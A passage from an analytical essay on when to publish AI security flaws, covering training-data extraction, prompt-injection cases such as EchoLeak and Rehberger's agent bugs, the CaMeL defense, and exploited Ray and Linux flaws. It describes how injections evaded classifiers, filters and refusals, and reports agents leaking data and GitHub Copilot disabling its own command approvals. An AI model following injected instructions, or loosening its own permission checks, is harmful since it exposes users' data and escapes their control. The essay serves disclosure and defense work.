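The case against publishing at day 90 is strongest for personal data. In November 2023, the researchers published the exact attack when OpenAI had only filtered requests and Azure was apparently exposed. People whose phone numbers were in the weights could not install an update, and most had no way of knowing they were affected. Six weeks later, Dropbox showed that the published method worked again with a small change, which others could have found too.

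Two facts make the danger smaller than it first appears. Nasr and colleagues confirmed personal details by finding them in public datasets, so the details they counted were already available elsewhere. Some danger remains, because a model can preserve information after its owner has deleted it from the web, and can assemble it more conveniently than a nine-terabyte archive. Secrecy was also already failing, since several other people had independently discovered the odd behaviour behind the attack in early August 2023 and discussed it publicly, though they didn't realise that the output was training data.

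Books are an easier case. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who wants a free copy of Harry Potter has simpler options than spending $120 to extract an imperfect one from Claude. Publication gave would-be pirates little help, so the 90 days of secrecy mainly helped the vendors.

Rights holders had good reason to want the results sooner. OpenAI had told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Two American rulings in 2025 treated training on books as fair use partly because the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce their work. In November 2025, when the four companies had the researchers' report, the High Court in London ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store its training data. The book results would probably not have changed a case about images, but authors preparing other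 cases could have used them.

A rule that delayed publication until the memorised text was removed would have kept the 2023 study secret for an unknown time. OpenAI received the first report in August 2023. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, a peer-reviewed successor to the original study, still recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models, using two different attacks. In March 2026, more than two and a half years after the first report, Liu and colleagues were extracting long passages from GPT-4o. Throughout this period, companies kept building products on these models, and vendors kept assuring courts that they held no copies.

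Publishing at 90 days was therefore right in both cases, but the 2023 researchers could have held back the exact prompt for longer. The general finding, how much text they extracted and what it cost were enough to warn companies against training on private data. OpenAI needed only five days to close the gap Dropbox found, so a few more weeks spent testing variations and checking Azure might have protected people while withholding little from the public.

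Ahmed and colleagues had less reason to withhold anything about the books, and they could usefully have said more about which systems were still exposed in December. An attacker could spend a few dollars to check whether Google's model was. An author, or a company choosing a model for its product, would have benefited from a list of when the researchers last tested each system and the result.

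## Prompt injection in assistants and agents, where the fix is a redesign

In prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The attack is most dangerous in agents, AI systems that can open files, visit websites or run commands for a user. Vendors have blocked some of these attacks in under two weeks, but the underlying weakness comes from how the products combine text from different sources. Removing it would mean redesigning the products, not just replacing the model, as a vendor can do when a model has memorised a book.

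### Instructions and data in the same text

A language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one continuous text. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes what happens when a VS Code user asks about a bug report. The editor adds relevant project files, information about the user and definitions of all the available tools to the question. If the model then uses a tool to fetch the bug report, the report becomes part of the same text. The model cannot reliably tell a command in the report from one the user typed.

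Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the user's input, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that prompt injection is harder to prevent because natural language has no fixed structure to check.

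One recommended defense is to label text from outside and tell the model not to follow instructions inside the labels. This probably helps, but the labels and the rule are just more text, so the model is no more certain to obey them than it is to obey a system prompt. A strict rule would also interfere with legitimate work. Someone who asks an agent to install a program usually wants it to follow the program's installation guide, which a stranger wrote. The source of an instruction is therefore not always enough to tell whether it is an attack.

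### EchoLeak and the five months it took to fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let an attacker steal this information just by sending the person an email. Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) reports that they had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-32711, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

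The attack began with an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Instructions in the email made the model put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The recipient's software contacted that address automatically when it displayed the answer, which sent the information to the attacker without the recipient having to click anything.

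Microsoft had safeguards against this, and the researchers got past each one. The email's wording evaded a classifier trained to spot prompt injections. A filter that removed outside links missed a less common link format. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that could fetch pages from elsewhere. Only the classifier dealt with the injection itself, while the other safeguards were ordinary software meant to stop information from leaving.

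Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May and deployed a fix on its servers that month. Aim published on 11 June, 131 to 161 days after its report. A 90-day deadline would have fallen between 1 April and 1 May, almost certainly before the fix was complete. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw like this. He said this was partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them.

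Even after the repair, Copilot has no reliable way to separate instructions from data when it reads an outside email. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing the link format and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside the organisation in some contexts. Those options keep untrusted text away from the model, but Copilot may then miss relevant information. Gruss said the long-term fix would need either a model that better distinguishes instructions from data or mandatory controls in the software around it.

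Fixing one attack route gives little protection against the next, as an earlier flaw shows. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on the same product that also began with an email and sent information out through a link, though the user had to click it. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. Aim reported EchoLeak about six months later. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that Aim had disclosed several attack chains to Microsoft, so the 2025 report covered more than one route.

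Google has had similar delays. Noma Security reported a prompt injection flaw in Gemini Enterprise in June 2025, and Google resolved it by November, according to SC Media. Tenable (2025) reported that a malicious agent on a Google service could steal a user's data. After 55 days, Google said it had fixed the bug but still had to address a possible bypass. Tenable agreed to postpone publication while Google worked on it, and Google finished writing the fixes two weeks later.

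Aim was probably right to wait too. Microsoft was making progress, could protect every customer at once, and reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. But Aim also hoped publication would make other vendors "wake up", and those vendors lost five months they could have used to check their own products. Aim Labs, the company's research group, says any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input might be vulnerable. Aim sells a product to prevent such attacks, so it has an interest in saying this, but research published that August strongly supports the claim.

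### Twenty-nine posts about AI agents

In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger posted almost daily on his blog, Embrace The Red, about flaws in AI agents, mostly tools that write and run code. His announcement, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), reports that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities. Some vendors fixed them within days, while others ignored his reports for months or stopped replying.

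Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts but gives no total for fixes. At least seven posts describe flaws that the vendor had fixed by publication, and at least eight describe flaws with no confirmed fix. Three of those eight posts concern one product, Devin. These are counts of posts, not separate reports. The table lists some of the cases with known dates.

| Product | Reported in 2025 | Outcome | Days after the report |
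|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 26 May | Fixed 6 June | 11 |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July | Fixed 17 July | 12 |
| Jules (Google) | 21 May | Published 13 August, not fully fixed | 84 |
| Windsurf | 30 May | Published in August, no answer about a fix | About 90 |
| Devin (Cognition) | 6 April | Published 6 August, no answer about a fix | 122 |
| OpenHands (All Hands AI) | 13 March | Published 10 August, no fix reported | 150 |

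Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and found that an "alarming number" of vendors had not fixed a problem within 90 or 120 days. He thought most of the unfixed flaws could not be repaired without making the tool much less useful, and called some tools "insecure as designed".

That explains some cases but not all. Devin could run any command and visit any website, and an agent is useful partly because of that freedom. But Jules could also leak data by loading an image, which Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* describes as quite easy to fix. Windsurf had the same problem, and Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot. Some of these vendors could have closed at least one route for leaking data within an ordinary disclosure window.

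Several of them don't seem to have tried. Cognition tells people who report vulnerabilities that it will acknowledge a report within 48 hours and fix a valid one as quickly as possible. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* says Cognition acknowledged the report after a few days, then did not answer questions about a fix or coordinated disclosure. Rehberger had recommended blocking outbound connections by default and asking users to approve sensitive actions outside the chat. Both are changes to the software around the model, and would have limited the damage from an injection even if the model still followed it.

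All Hands AI took 17 days and two follow-up messages to acknowledge Rehberger's report, according to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*. The company did not reply when he wrote again after 90 days. Four days after Rehberger published, Brennan (2025) wrote on the OpenHands website, in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, that the problem was serious for agents that run without supervision and that people could take steps to mitigate it. Publication seems to have prompted a response that five months of private notice had not, although the timing doesn't prove it.

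The quick fixes also depended on users installing updates, because Amazon Q Developer runs inside the user's own editor. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* says Amazon patched one of the tool's flaws "quietly". Rehberger's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025) dates the advisory to 7 October, 82 days after the fix in the table. Until then, people with an old version had little reason to think that the update mattered. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged Rehberger's posts and said the attacks required an open chat and intentional access to a malicious file. That is weak reassurance, because programmers routinely open unfamiliar files.

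### Flaws that vendors consider intended

The fix for Claude Code took only 11 days because it concerned a short list of commands that Anthropic had approved as harmless, which Claude Code ran without its usual permission prompt. A few of these could send small amounts of data over the internet. Anthropic could deal with the reported commands without redesigning the product.

The same approach left other gaps. Microsoft (2026) found that when Claude Code ran as an automated helper on GitHub, it removed secret keys from the environment of the commands it started, but its file-reading tool could still read them. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128. Microsoft still advises treating these workflows as high-risk if they process text from strangers and can access secrets.

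In its bounty rules, Anthropic announces a broader rework of the permission prompt, which makes sense given how similar these flaws are. But closing new reports as duplicates could leave a working attack open until the rework is finished. Anthropic should block the reported route immediately if it can, and give the reporter a date for the rest of the fix.

Some behaviour will remain even after the rework because Anthropic does not consider it a flaw. Users can let Claude Code edit files without asking. Other software on the computer may then run an edited file, and Anthropic says this is the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. This is fair if users understand what they are accepting, but it would be less fair if the product edited files this way by default. GitHub Copilot could write files without the user's consent and change its own settings to stop asking before it ran commands.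 Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it in August 2025.

Cursor has taken a position like Anthropic's. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a reply on Cursor's forum saying that its agent can read files without confirmation "by design". Anthropic also closed an earlier report from Rehberger, in which an agent that controlled a computer visited a web page, then downloaded and ran a malicious program. Anthropic closed the report because its disclaimer already described the risk, but a disclaimer only warns customers to be careful and does not make the attack harder.

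It can also be unclear whose design is at fault. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. In April 2026, OX Security traced four families of attack to one decision in Anthropic's MCP software kit, according to PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)*. In Windsurf, malicious web content could add an attacker's program to the file that lists the user's tools, and the kit then started that program without asking the user.

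The kit is supposed to start the listed programs, and Windsurf should not have let a web page change the list. But a safer default in the kit would protect users of many products, including ones whose makers have not noticed the problem. A reporter must therefore decide whether the disclosure deadline is met when Windsurf closes its own gap or when Anthropic changes the kit. Windsurf's fix is enough to publish the details of the Windsurf attack, but it does little for other products built on the kit.

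If a vendor says a behaviour is intended and will not change, there is no fix to wait for before disclosing it. Project Zero's practice of publishing after a vendor declines to fix a bug suits these cases well, because users at least learn what to avoid or switch off.

### Keeping instructions away from untrusted text

CaMeL, a design researchers proposed in 2025, is meant to limit what an injection can do even if a model acts on it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the latest invoice from a supplier and send the amount to the accounts department. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

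1. A model that sees the user's request, but none of the emails, writes a short program. The program searches for the invoice, extracts the amount and sends it to accounts.
2. A separate model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the invoice can't make it send a message or open another file.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin. The amount came from an outside email, and the address of the accounts department came from the user.
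4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these labels against a set of rules. It might allow an outside amount in a message to accounts but stop a message whose recipient's address came from the invoice.

The protection comes from the second and fourth steps. An attacker can still make the reading model return the wrong amount, but cannot add a new step to the program, and the software checks where the data is going. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines how companies could deploy the design, contrasts it with a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL's rules can depend on where the message's contents came from.

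This design would probably have stopped an attack like EchoLeak if its rules covered links and images in the assistant's answers as well as outgoing messages. The rules would have to stop the user's software from contacting an address supplied by an outside email, particularly if the address contained internal data. A developer who forgot that displaying an image sends a request would have left the same attack possible. With this design, developers have to write complete rules, which is hard but familiar engineering, instead of trying to recognise malicious language, which nobody can do reliably.

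CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some of Python's features make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. The paper proposes a simpler, purpose-built language. Switching to it would be another redesign, and every product would still need its own rules.

The larger drawback is reduced usefulness. The invoice request works well because the assistant can plan every step before it reads any outside content. But a coding agent asked to fix a bug has to read the bug report to learn what to do next, and a stranger may have written it. If the rules prevent the report from influencing the agent's actions, the agent can't do much of the job. If the product asks users to approve every such action, they may stop reading the requests. CaMeL therefore suits office assistants with predictable tasks better than coding agents like Devin or Jules.

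A vendor could offer one mode that plans in advance and has access to private data, and another that explores freely but has no such access. Users would lose some convenience when a task needed both. This separation is still a more realistic goal for a disclosure deadline than "fix prompt injection", because a tester can check whether the exploring mode has access to private data.

### Training models to resist injections

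Vendors could try to avoid these costs by training models to ignore injected instructions, but attackers have found this resistance fairly easy to get around. Rehberger found that Claude sometimes refused to send data to web addresses associated with security testing, but always sent it to an address that wasn't. Devin often refused an attack delivered all at once, but consistently followed it when he split it into stages. These demonstrations were by one skilled researcher in 2025, so they don't give a success rate for later models.

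A more capable model can also be easier to attack. In February 2024, someone reported to Google that its models could follow instructions written in invisible characters, and Google accepted the report as a valid bug. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says those models were less capable, but Gemini 2.5 often followed the hidden instructions. In August 2025, almost 18 months after the report, Jules had the same weakness because it ran on Gemini. Rehberger's December slides still listed the problem as unaddressed in Gemini 3.

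Fixing this weakness does not require retraining. Ordinary software can remove the invisible characters before the model receives the text, and the coding tool Amp has fixed the flaw in its own product. If Google removed them from every request to Gemini, it would protect all the products built on the model. If each product has to do it separately, any new one can repeat the mistake. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which Rehberger believes does not intend to change how its models handle these characters.

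Going back to an older model can be quicker than training a better one. In April 2025, Tenable (2025) reported a prompt injection that could expose personal information stored by Gemini, and Google reduced the immediate risk by rolling back the vulnerable model. A rollback is only a temporary option, because customers expect newer models and the old one may have unreported weaknesses.

### Running two disclosure clocks

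If a redesign takes years, a reporter could publish the general weakness at once and hold back the specific exploit until the vendor has blocked it. Users could then protect themselves early, and the vendor would have time to block the exploit but could not hide the weakness.

Aikido, a security company, did something like this with coding agents that run automatically on GitHub. CyberScoop reports that Aikido's findings led Google to fix its Gemini CLI tool. Aikido then published the general weakness, which it said was not confined to Gemini, along with some simple commands, but withheld other evidence while it worked with many large companies that were still affected. This seems better than publishing nothing until all those companies had finished, because others using these agents could start checking their own settings.

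Rehberger tried a version of it with Windsurf after three months without an answer. Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* names the two features that could leak data and suggests how to restrict them, but withholds the text of the injection because Windsurf had not fixed the flaws. Withholding the text probably did not protect users for long, because an attacker who knew which features to target could probably have written it. Rehberger says in his slides that injections often work across different agents, and the one he used against OpenHands was almost the same as one he had published for Claude.

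HiddenLayer also found much the same flaw and, according to its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), reported it to Windsurf on 1 August, 63 days after Rehberger did and before he published. HiddenLayer got no reply and published a description of a working attack on 17 October. Other researchers independently reported two more flaws from Rehberger's series, one in GitHub Copilot and one in an Anthropic tool. A reporter therefore can't assume that a prompt injection exploit will stay secret through a long redesign.

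Even a general notice may now give away too much. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) relays an account from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, a website was receiving probes for the flaw. Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable, but that would leave attackers plenty of time. Willison adds that the slightest hint of a new bug can now be enough for a coding agent to find it.

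That is strong evidence against publishing a detailed hint about open-source code. It applies less well to Copilot, whose code and patches are not public. A coding agent installed on the user's computer falls in between. Rehberger found Claude Code's list of approved commands by searching the program on his machine, then asked Claude whether any of them could leak data. An attacker who read a notice saying that one of the approved commands was unsafe would have known to check that list.

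How long to withhold an exploit should therefore depend on how hard it was to find. Dahlman made a similar point in April 2026 on a mailing list where open-source developers may keep a flaw secret for at most 14 days. Another member, Jeremy Stanley, was tempted to give up on secrecy for any flaw found with a language model's help. Dahlman replied that a flaw found by a small model on a home computer is different from one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. By that standard, the Windsurf exploit needed little secrecy, while EchoLeak needed more because it took a specialist team three months and depended on an unusual combination of gaps.

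Separate deadlines for the first notice and the technical details could have worked for EchoLeak if the first notice had been very general. In January 2025, Aim could have said that outside emails might influence Copilot's answers and expose internal data, and advised cautious customers to keep outside email away from Copilot. This would have given attackers little new information because similar attacks were already public. Aim could have sent other vendors more detail in private. It would have kept the link format and the approved Microsoft service secret until Microsoft had blocked them and Aim had tested some variations.

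The second clock also needs a final date. Without one, a vendor could keep an exploit secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair, and users would have only a vague warning about a flaw that attackers might already know in detail. A sensible default would be to publish at 90 days, with short extensions for a vendor that is visibly closing the reported route, as Google was when Tenable agreed to wait. An unfinished redesign of the whole product should not extend the deadline. A vendor that does not reply should get no extension, since Devin's users gained nothing from the last 32 of the 122 days Rehberger waited.

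## Flaws already under attack, from Ray servers to the Linux kernel

Keeping an exploit secret protects people only while attackers don't have it. After that, secrecy mainly hides the flaw from people who could defend themselves, such as an administrator who could take a server off the internet. This is why Project Zero and Anthropic have allowed about a week instead of 90 days when attackers are already using a serious flaw. This reasoning holds only if someone outside the vendor can act on the news. That was true for users of Ray, a system for running AI workloads, and of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Attackers exploited both, and in each case users learned of a flaw before they had a complete fix.

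### Ray's missing login

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work, such as training a model, across many computers. Users submit code through a web dashboard or a programming interface, and Ray runs it. For years Ray could not check who was submitting code, so anyone who could reach a Ray server over the internet could run programs on it.

The security company Bishop Fox described this flaw and two others in a 2023 advisory. The missing login became CVE-2023-48022, dated 28 November in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities (OSV, *CVE-2023-48022*, 2023). Two days later, Ray's maker, Anyscale, said it had fixed four of five newly published flaws but did not consider the missing login a vulnerability. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, and that users must keep untrusted machines away from it. Anyscale had avoided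 adding a login because users might trust it too much and neglect the security of the surrounding network, but it promised one in a future release.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) write in *ShadowRay 2.0* that their company, Oligo Security, saw attackers using the flaw in late 2023. By the time Oligo made the attacks public in March 2024, attackers had compromised thousands of servers to steal secrets and mine cryptocurrency. In early November 2025, Oligo found a new campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. On 5 November, GitLab removed the account they were using to distribute malware, but by 10 November they were distributing it from GitHub instead.

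Between Oligo's two reports, the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet grew from a few thousand to more than 230,000. The size of the increase is uncertain because it is described as tenfold in a caption in the second report, which would put the earlier number nearer 20,000. Some of the servers are decoys to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. But attacks were clearly increasing. The security company TXOne Networks saw only sporadic attempts to exploit the flaw in 2024, then 45 in October 2025 and 386 in November.

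Anyscale added a login in Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, almost two years after promising it. If the server's owner turns the feature on, anyone submitting code must present a secret token. It was still optional in August 2026, when Saglam wrote in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026) that Anyscale was working towards making it the default.

Anyscale's original position was reasonable for customers with well-guarded private networks, but a second flaw weakened it. Version 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, which let a malicious web page use a developer's browser to send commands to a copy of Ray on the same computer. A private network would not have stopped this, because the commands came from the developer's own machine. Saglam says a token would have, and calls tokens "a direct and effective control" against such attacks. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the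 company's fear in 2023 that a login would give users false confidence.

If Bishop Fox had waited for a fix, it would have kept quiet for two years about a flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Publishing was right, but it protected too few people. For most of that time the CVE entry could not list a safe version, so administrators had to understand the warning and check their own network settings, which many apparently didn't do.

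The CVE programme has also struggled with a flaw that the vendor considers intended behaviour. CVE-2023-48022 remains in the catalogue, marked as disputed. In December 2025 the programme withdrew a second identifier, which covered the new login being off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* gives two reasons: the second entry conflicted with the first, and Anyscale's security model did not treat the default as a vulnerability. The first reason is sound, but the second lets a vendor decide whether a flaw in its own product counts as a vulnerability. A server running a current version of Ray can still accept code from anyone who can reach it, and its version number doesn't show whether it does.

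### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

In spring 2026, researchers published several Linux kernel flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the first, Copy Fail, partly with Theori's AI scanning tool, Xint Code, and reported it on 23 March. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, kernel developers added a patch on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 29 April.

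The 28 days between the patch and publication should have served as an adoption period, but some major Linux distributions, which package the kernel for users, had still not shipped the fix by then. The flaw received its CVE identifier only a week before publication, so some of them may not have realised the patch was urgent.

On 1 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. DeepStrike, a security company, points out that a listing means CISA has enough evidence of exploitation, but that it doesn't indicate the number of victims or the scale of the attacks.

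Dirty Frag consists of two related flaws, one in ESP, which many virtual private networks use, and one in RxRPC, which supports a network file system. Hyunwoo Kim reported them privately to the kernel's security team on 29 and 30 April and posted patches to a public development list. This is normal for Linux, where developers often fix a flaw in the open without mentioning that it is a security problem. According to Reconix, another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported the ESP flaw nine hours after Kim.

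On 7 May, Kim gave the distributions the details under an embargo until 12 May. The same day, a researcher using the name SiCk published a working exploit for the ESP flaw. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim then published everything, with the distributions' agreement, although the RxRPC flaw was still unpatched.

People widely described this as a broken embargo, but SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, denied any contact with those who had agreed to it. After seeing another researcher, Brad Spengler, publicly compare the ESP fix to Copy Fail, SiCk read the fix and worked out the attack. James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and added that the case showed how quickly people were turning fixes into exploits. The embargo could not have stopped SiCk, because it covered Kim's explanation of the flaw but not the patch.

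On 8 May, Microsoft (2026) reported limited attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. In these attacks, someone logged in to a server remotely, gained full control and tampered with its files. A patch for the ESP flaw came out that day, but there was none for RxRPC, so Microsoft advised administrators to consider disabling the affected parts of the kernel. Disabling ESP breaks many virtual private networks, so some administrators lost a service they needed.

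Kim had good reason to publish the ESP details once an exploit was out, but less reason to publish the RxRPC details too. Kim's proposed patch for the RxRPC flaw had been public since 29 April, so a determined attacker could have found the flaw, but a complete exploit saved attackers the work of writing one. Telling administrators to disable both components would have given them much of the same protection without publishing the second exploit.

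A week later, on 14 May, Microsoft reported a related flaw, Fragnesia, and recommended the same temporary measures for anyone who could not install the patch. Disabling a component can protect against undiscovered flaws, which a patch for one coding error usually can't.

### How quickly other people find the same flaw

Researchers were independently finding the same flaws long before AI tools. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) gives the example of a 2009 Windows flaw with at least six independent finders. The question is therefore how much AI speeds this up, and most of the evidence comes from maintainers' experience rather than controlled measurements.

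The Linux kernel maintainers' private security list received two or three reports a week about two years ago, and between five and ten a day by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux...*. That is at least an elevenfold increase. Most of the reports were sound, but many described the same flaws. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, has seen different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

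These figures are good evidence that many people now search the kernel with similar tools. They do not show what share of AI-found flaws somebody else finds within a week or a month, which is the number needed to set a disclosure policy. Maintainers are also more likely to remember a flaw that five people reported than one that only one person reported.

In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, goes further. He argues that a 90-day disclosure window is too long because it is based on the assumption that the finder is probably alone and the vendor has a head start. When he reported a flaw that let people get goods from an online shop for free, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Anand asks how many others found it and kept quiet.

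How much this matters depends on how often others find the flaw. If they find it independently at an average rate of r per day, the chance that nobody else has found it after t days is e^(−rt). If someone else finds it once a year on average, it has a 78% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If someone else finds it every 30 days on average, that chance falls to 5%, though the chance of it staying secret for seven days is still 79%. At the rate in Anand's example, about one new finder every four days, the chance of it staying secret for even a week is less than 20%.

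Anand's shop flaw is probably an extreme case, and the formula treats discoveries as independent when they often happen close together. Copy Fail became public on the day Kim reported the first part of Dirty Frag, so it may have led both Kim and Chen to look at similar code. If so, rediscovery is probably more likely just after someone publishes a related flaw, and a reporter should review the disclosure date then.

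In an experiment quoted by jericho.blog, the security company Aisle gave eight small, cheap models the code containing a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased as a discovery by its Mythos model. All eight detected it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But Aisle had already isolated the relevant code. Finding a flaw in a few functions is much easier than choosing those functions from an entire operating system, so the experiment mainly shows how useful a hint can be.

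### From patch to exploit

Attackers have long compared old and new versions of a program to find out what a patch fixed. Anand tried this with security patches for React, a widely used web framework. With a language model's help, he built a working exploit in 30 minutes. He says this would once have taken an experienced engineer days. He describes a single attempt, and The Decoder gives no comparison with someone working on the same patch without a model.

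Dirty Frag is weaker evidence about AI than some accounts suggest. SiCk told iTnews that no AI was used to discover the flaw, so a person who knew what to look for was fast enough. According to Reconix's timeline, the fix reached the kernel's networking code on 7 May, the day SiCk published, although an earlier version had been public since 4 May. SiCk had worked from the public fix, and Microsoft had said only that the attacks might involve one of two flaws, but The Decoder writes that outsiders discovered the flaw independently and that Microsoft confirmed active exploitation.

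Still, Anand's conclusion about patches is probably right for software whose code is public, and Project Zero gave a similar reason for ending its adoption period. The same reasoning does not apply well to hosted AI models, because when a vendor retrains a model or adjusts a classifier on its own servers, outsiders cannot compare the old and new weights. They can notice that some requests no longer work, but this gives them much less information than a patch. The argument from rediscovery does apply, because anyone with an account can look for the same jailbreak. A vendor retraining a hosted model should therefore worry more about other people finding the flaw independently than about the fix revealing it.

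### Why some maintainers still keep embargoes

The Linux kernel project has gone furthest in giving up secrecy. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers often find such flaws on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that these flaws are "pretty much by definition not secret". Reporters must still keep the code that triggers the flaw out of public reports and offer it to maintainers privately.

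If a flaw is not yet public, Linux kernel developers will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or exceptionally 14, to allow time for testing and large rollouts. This is a sensible compromise for the kernel, whose developers fix flaws quickly and benefit from having more people look at each one. But the limit starts only when the fix is ready, so a model vendor following the same rule could spend a year retraining before it applied. The vendor would need a separate limit on how long it could take to produce the fix.

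Other open-source maintainers have been more cautious. The projects for which Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports still allow embargoes of up to 90 days. In a reply on the oss-security mailing list, Stanley gave several reasons for making reports public immediately. Handling so many in private was causing accidental leaks, and more volunteers could help with public reports. Some developers were also sharing details of embargoed flaws with outside companies by asking AI services to help fix them.

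Stanley's colleagues gave him good reasons to wait. Models took about six months to absorb new data, they said, so a flaw someone typed into a chatbot was unlikely to reach other users through training during a 90-day embargo. Searching for flaws with AI also took time and money. The second reason is weakening as models improve, but it still applies to flaws that take a long, expensive search to find. Stanley decided to keep the embargoes for now and urged colleagues to use them only when necessary.

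Dahlman gave a stronger reason, which is that AI has made flaws much easier to find but not correspondingly easier to fix. If every report becomes an emergency, maintainers have to keep dropping one repair to start another, and all the repairs take longer. He would reserve immediate disclosure for real emergencies.

Dahlman's argument is even stronger for AI models, because retraining needs computing time and a long round of tests. A team that abandons a training run for each new report may never finish one.

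### What seven days can require

A seven-day deadline for an exploited flaw can require the vendor to stop the attack people are using, but it cannot sensibly require a retrained model, so the underlying weakness may remain. Vendors have several ways to stop such an attack.

| Measure | Example | Time taken | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a filter | OpenAI, after Dropbox's report on ChatGPT | 5 days | A reworded attack may still work |
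| Training a new classifier | Anthropic, for Fable 5 | At most 18 days | It blocks some harmless requests |
| Disabling a feature | Administrators, for Dirty Frag | As soon as each one acted | Anyone who needs the feature loses it |
| Withdrawing the model | Anthropic, for Fable 5 | Under 5 hours | Every user loses the service |
| Warning the public | Microsoft, about Dirty Frag | 1 day after publication | It protects only people who can act on it |

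A filter is the best first step if it stops variations of the reported attack as well as the attack itself. If the vendor can't show this by day seven, it should disable the feature that makes the attack harmful until it can. An assistant that leaks data when it reads email could lose access to outside messages, and a coding agent might have to ask the user before each connection to the internet. These restrictions would annoy users, but they target the attack much more precisely than withdrawing the product would.

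Withdrawal is justified when the possible harm is severe and the vendor has no narrower way to prevent it. A jailbreak that reliably gives people instructions for a biological weapon would qualify, but one that produces insulting jokes would not, even if thousands of people were using it. Withdrawal does not help with open-weight models already in circulation, so warnings and protections in the surrounding software matter more for those models.

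The public warning should come within the week even if another measure has worked. Microsoft set a good example in its Dirty Frag notice by naming the affected components, listing temporary measures and telling readers that one flaw had no patch. An AI vendor could be just as specific about which feature to avoid without revealing the attack. A warning alone may not be enough, since the number of exposed Ray servers kept rising for more than a year after Oligo publicised the attacks.

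Vendors also have to deal with attacks that succeeded before the mitigation. Microsoft told administrators that disabling the vulnerable components would not necessarily undo changes an attacker had already made, and advised them to check important files. Users of a hosted assistant usually can't do a similar check. If a prompt injection sent their files to a stranger in March, a filter added in April doesn't get them back, and the vendor may be the only one with logs of what happened. A seven-day deadline should therefore also require the vendor to start searching its logs and notifying any affected customers it finds.

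### One misuse or many

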